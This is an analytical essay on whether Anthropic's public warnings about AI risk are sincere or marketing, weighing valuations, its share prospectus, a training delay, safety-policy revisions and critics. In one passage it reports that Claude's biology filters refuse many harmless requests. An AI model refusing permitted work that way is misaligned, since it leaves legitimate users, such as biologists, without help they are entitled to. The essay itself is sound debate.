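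The companies that want fewer rules have had more money behind them than Anthropic has. They have also lobbied in the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. If strict AI rules were a good way for large companies to shut out small ones, one would expect more large companies to fund efforts to pass them. But some may oppose rules in public while shaping them in private, as the experts in the 2024 study feared.

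Anthropic's donations don't show whether its motives are sincere or self-serving, because a company with either motive would support the same candidates. Two such companies would differ only on details, such as whether a bill sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, who pays the evaluators, and how hard it is to switch off Claude.

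## Whether the warnings pay, and whether Anthropic acts on them

Anthropic's financial accounts and conduct are better evidence of its motives than its political donations are. If the warnings work as advertising, investors should pay more for Anthropic because of them. If its leaders believe what they say, we should see the company sometimes give up money for safety without being forced to.

### Warnings and valuations

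Anthropic grew rich quickly. Its first funding round raised $124 million in May 2021, according to Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a public sale at $83 a share that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, and a private sale brought in another $26 billion. In June 2025, more than a year before the listing, Albergotti reported in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* that critics accused Anthropic of using AI safety and regulation to consolidate power and increase its valuation.

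The table lists five valuations of Anthropic, with its annualized revenue at the time and a well-known warning for each. The figures come from Dubach, Big Technology, Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026), Amodei's October 2025 statement and reports of the listing. The fourth column is the valuation divided by the revenue.

| When | Valuation | Revenue at a yearly rate | Valuation per dollar of revenue | Warning |
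|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61 billion | $1.4 billion | $44 | Amodei on entry-level jobs, nearly three months later |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $7 billion (October) | $26 | Clark's speech, a month later |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | About $10 billion | $38 | *The Adolescence of Technology*, weeks earlier |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | $21 | Claude Mythos Preview, a month earlier |
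| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion (July to September) | $22 | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, two months earlier |

The fourth column doesn't support the charge that warnings raised Anthropic's valuation, though a critic can find a warning near every valuation. Between March 2025 and November 2026, revenue grew about 48-fold and the valuation about 25-fold, so rising sales more than account for the higher valuation. If the warnings had persuaded investors to pay more for the same business, the valuation per dollar of revenue should have risen, but it roughly halved.

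That isn't conclusive. The ratio normally falls as a young company grows, and the warnings may have attracted customers as well as investors. The ratio also jumped in February 2026, just after Amodei's long essay on AI's dangers, but that jump is calculated from a revenue figure of $10 billion, which was probably out of date by then. If revenue had already reached a rate of $14 billion a year, the ratio would have been 27, about the same as in the autumn.

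Tech Trenches, a working programmer's blog, bases the charge on dates alone. Clark's co-written essay on self-improving AI is dated 4 June, three days after Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing. Amodei's first pacing essay came ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and his second eleven days after the listing. The blogger admits he can't prove that anyone timed the essays, but says he doesn't need to.

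The blogger needs to account for chance, because Anthropic had at least nine launches and financing events in the first eleven months of 2026. The periods within eleven days of those events cover about 150 of the 334 days, so a warning on a random date would fall in one of them nearly half the time. All three warnings would do so by luck about one time in eleven, or one time in five if Anthropic's other model releases raised the coverage to 60 per cent of the year. He also chose which warnings to count.

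A common cause is a more likely reason than luck or planning for launches, funding rounds and warnings to bunch together. A more capable model gives Anthropic more to sell and Amodei more to worry about. OpenAI provides a rough comparison. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, a few weeks before Sam Altman mocked Anthropic for "fear-based marketing". Altman has issued warnings of his own, but investors plainly didn't need Amodei's to value OpenAI so highly.

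### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, listed its own risks in only 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length proves little, because lawyers tend to include every risk. Shareholders who lose money find it harder to sue over a risk that the company disclosed.

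The passages on the cost of safety are more useful. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports Anthropic's warning that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Wang and Soni (2026), who had seen an earlier draft, report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and the return on it unclear. Anthropic also listed its leaders' public statements as a business risk. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, lists the consequences the company feared, including investigations, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that could affect its staff.

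If Anthropic's warnings were pure advertising, it would have little reason to tell buyers that they might be expensive. But these are only possible expenses, and Anthropic didn't disclose how much it spends on safety. The nearest figure, which Wang and Soni also report, is that safety took up about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in one week in July.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger from AI is very great, made the opposite complaint from most journalists. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he wrote that the company had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) as ordinary engineering. If doom attracted investors, the S-1, a document written for them, would be the natural place to emphasise it, but it was less gloomy than Amodei's public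 essays.

Extinction is also an unusual risk for investors because it would make every investment worthless, whereas a lawsuit or a delay makes Anthropic's shares worth less than other shares. Mowshowitz jokes about Anthropic's bonds that if the company kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". This is a bleak answer to Senator Moreno, who had asked how Amodei could sell shares while warning of extinction. It also means that Anthropic loses little by warning investors of extinction, so the warnings in the S-1 are weak evidence of sincerity.

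The accounts weaken the critics' theory that Anthropic wants a slowdown because it is running out of money. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the amount it counted as owing on them rose with the company's value. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion, so it had used up only about $9.4 billion since its founding.

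Anthropic's future bills are much larger. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Anthropic must pay many of them whether or not it uses the chips. A slowdown would therefore reduce its revenue more easily than its costs. On his reading of the S-1, Anthropic's central business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company would lose to rivals if it failed to do this. Five weeks later Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on that process. Both the plan and the proposal could be sincere, since a company may want a limit that binds everyone and still refuse to fall behind without one.

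### The shares on 30 November

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on a Monday, with the news that Anthropic was delaying its next model. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, from $91.88 to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares. The rise therefore added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, which gives critics a strong example of a warning that pays.

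However, MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of Amodei's essay. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle For Nasdaq* reports an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research firm, that investors could trade only about 6 per cent of the company. A large order moves the price more when few shares are for sale. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, an automated market report, listed growing revenue, the index addition and a wider recovery in AI shares as positives, and classed the delay as neutral.

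The index doesn't fully explain the rise either. MSCI had announced its decision about ten days earlier, so traders had time to buy in advance. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7 per cent on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 index in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*. Anthropic's own price was also volatile. It closed at $97.17 on its first day and fell below $83 within about a week, a loss of more than 14 per cent, so a one-day gain of 16 per cent is less remarkable than it sounds.

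Anthropic had already disclosed in the S-1 that it was putting off the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month, so anyone who read the filing knew about the delay before buying at $83. The essay contained other news, but it is hard to see why a short wait before using new models for research would make a company worth $260 billion more.

The daily figures can't separate the essay's effect from the index's, but a minute-by-minute comparison of Anthropic's price with those of other AI companies after publication could test it. Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, also says it can't tell how much of the rise came from the essay. It concludes that the market didn't see the six weeks as a cost, but investors may have allowed for that cost weeks earlier.

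### What Anthropic has given up

The share price is a test of whether the warnings pay. Whether the leaders believe them has to be judged by what they do, and the useful evidence is actions that someone who didn't hold the stated belief would lose by taking. An action is weak evidence if it required little sacrifice or if the company had another good reason for it.

In October 2026, Amodei gave his own list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He was replying on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over its leaked bill and its wider record. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei also conceded the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

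One of the nine was holding back Mythos. Anthropic first had models of that class in February 2026 and didn't put one on general sale until June. Amodei wrote that it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He gave no dollar figure, so any estimate is rough. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, or about $2.7 billion a month. If general sales would have raised revenue by a tenth, an invented figure, the four-month delay cost about $1.1 billion.

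Mythos's lead may itself have been worth more. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was nearly as good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had therefore kept Mythos off general sale for about half of the eight months when Mythos was well ahead of that competitor.

A purely selfish company might also have held Mythos back for a while. Selling a powerful hacking tool to the public invites lawsuits, and the government's order against Fable 5 in June showed how officials might react. The partners who received Mythos early also gave Anthropic a lot of attention. These reasons make the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic was acting on its warnings, though they would probably justify waiting less than four months. Anthropic could also afford the delay, since its revenue rate more than quadrupled in the first five months of the year.

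Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, including those that operate through other countries. Amodei believes that no other frontier company does this. He says it has cost "significant short-term business" but doesn't say how much. The policy has some benefit for Anthropic because it makes it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers, though he says such copying is generally not a major commercial threat. The refusal is mainly evidence that he believes, as he says, that AI will matter a great deal to military power, and someone could believe that while thinking talk of runaway AI is nonsense.

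The same list includes a contribution of 5 per cent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5 per cent of the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion at the listing price, far more than any plausible estimate for Mythos. But it is poor evidence that Amodei fears AI, because people also give money away out of generosity or for publicity. The strict filters on biology questions are better evidence, though they cost less. They refuse so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors use this in their marketing against Claude.

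The most recent evidence on whether Anthropic acts on its warnings is the delay of its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explains the delay. Anthropic moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior technical leaders. These staff are only about 2 or 3 per cent of its 5,300 employees, but a larger share of the people who make models more capable.

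Revenue grew 45 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026. If all this growth came from new models and the delay pushed every future gain back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay, or about $2.6 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. Unless a rival uses the delay to take customers permanently, the true cost is probably well below that, because existing models keep selling.

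METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, the six-week delay covers as much progress as twelve weeks did before. But the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

### Delays that outsiders can't check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The blogger still believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the company did so. Under its agreements with SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which it expected to happen in December, according to Hindustan Times'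 *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company waiting for more chips might lose little by starting a big training run in January. No source connects the schedule to the supply of chips, but outsiders can't rule out a connection.

Anthropic also kept releasing products after Amodei first asked the industry to slow down. Opus 5.5 came out ten days later, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the listing. The company has since paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Amodei's strategy depends on staying at the frontier, because he thinks Anthropic can raise other companies' standards much more effectively from there. Each delay therefore reduces the lead that the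 strategy requires, which limits how cautious the company can be by its own reasoning.

Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei describes the new steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic used to have a permanent commitment in its 2023 safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised not to release a model it judged too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. The policy's third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise that Anthropic would slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks.

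Anthropic dropped the promise in the same month that investors valued it at $380 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the change, cites calculations by the data firm PitchBook that this valuation made sense only if Anthropic's revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the rate it had reached by the autumn. The commentary argues that a company with $30 billion of new money and a need for that much growth couldn't stop alone while competitors raced ahead. It accepts that the company's defence, that an honest limit is better than a promise it wouldn't keep, may be entirely true. It also reports a warning that companies which copied Anthropic's policy might now copy the retreat.

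The money is a plausible motive, but a company that had raised nothing might have made the same change for fear of falling behind. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Investors have less power over the founders than commentators suggest, at least since the listing. Mowshowitz explains that the founders jointly control a single special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. If they decided to stop, other shareholders couldn't simply outvote them, though lenders, staff and suppliers could still make stopping very painful.

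Anthropic had also changed an earlier promise as it came due. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth level of safety precautions before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it hadn't fully defined the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said an October 2024 revision had replaced it. The company added that its current policy set out which capabilities would require the fourth level, though Obsolete noted that the policy lacked the detailed warning signs Anthropic had originally promised.

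Anthropic published the revisions, which is better than breaking a promise in secret. But a pledge is valuable because it lets outsiders know in advance what the company will do when caution works against its interests. Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That leaves the decision to people who have a strong incentive to keep believing that they can.

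### Critics who want more caution

Some of the harshest criticisms of Anthropic come from people who share Amodei's fears. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that 14 days is far too short a wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six such waits would give humanity only 84 extra days.

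Häggström calls the assumption of six generations optimistic, since there may be fewer. He also generously assumes that the company makes no progress during each wait, although its researchers could keep working with older models. His method gives a much longer total delay for the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law, 360 to 540 days over six generations. But Lifland estimated that the law would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, so Häggström's method probably overstates the delay from any waiting period.

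Häggström's main complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally, and he wants the company to stop by itself and raise public awareness. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped completely and the others carried on, that might also cause a delay of only a few months. A longer delay would depend on how many people the stop shocked into action. A public halt by a company worth over a trillion dollars would be extraordinary news, but nobody knows whether it would persuade governments to stop the other companies or just send Anthropic's customers to OpenAI.

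Mowshowitz (2026) is less absolute. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture and with taking bold stands at real cost, but judges the culture still inadequate. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is an excellent company if care and competence can solve the dangers, but if the dangers go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone". He accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but says that other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them. If he is right, those decisions are weaker evidence of its principles.

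Liron Shapira thinks Anthropic does harm by existing. In the debate that Albergotti quoted, he said that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI", and accused the company of "tractability washing", making an unsolved problem look manageable. OpenAI, Google and Meta were all building AI before Anthropic existed, so they hardly needed its permission. His argument works better for people who might otherwise have stayed away, such as a worried researcher who would never join a reckless company but may join a careful one. A worried politician may also relax after hearing that careful people are in charge. Shapira's opponent in the debate, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

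All these critics accept that Anthropic's staff are worried, or at least never accuse them of inventing the danger. They think the company understates the risk, which counts against the charge of fear-mongering. Their complaint may support a different accusation, that Amodei's fear is real but he sets it aside when it conflicts with keeping Anthropic in the lead.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon also gave up money when he left Anthropic in September 2026. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, meaning before they fully belonged to him. The size of his grant hasn't been published, but at the listing price, one millionth of the company was worth about $1.5 million, and he resigned ten weeks before the shares began trading. Someone who thought the warnings were a sales technique would have had a very good reason to keep quiet until the end of November, and perhaps much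 longer.

If someone paid the public relations firm that sought an interview for him, the public should know who, because that person's interests may have shaped which parts of his story people heard. But he still gave up his shares, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is much weaker evidence about Amodei, whose company he was criticising.

Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and stayed at Anthropic. He estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, or roughly 1 per cent a year. This estimate can't be checked against past cases. Publicly contradicting an employer is risky at most companies, but Amodei had said he mostly agreed with Coxon too, so Hubinger probably risked little at work. People who expect catastrophe are more likely to take safety jobs at Anthropic, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than the same agreement among randomly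 chosen researchers.

Hubinger's decision to stay is consistent with his estimate if he thinks his work there lowers the number. Häggström would tell him to leave. Neither can know how many of his potential replacements would worry as much as he does.
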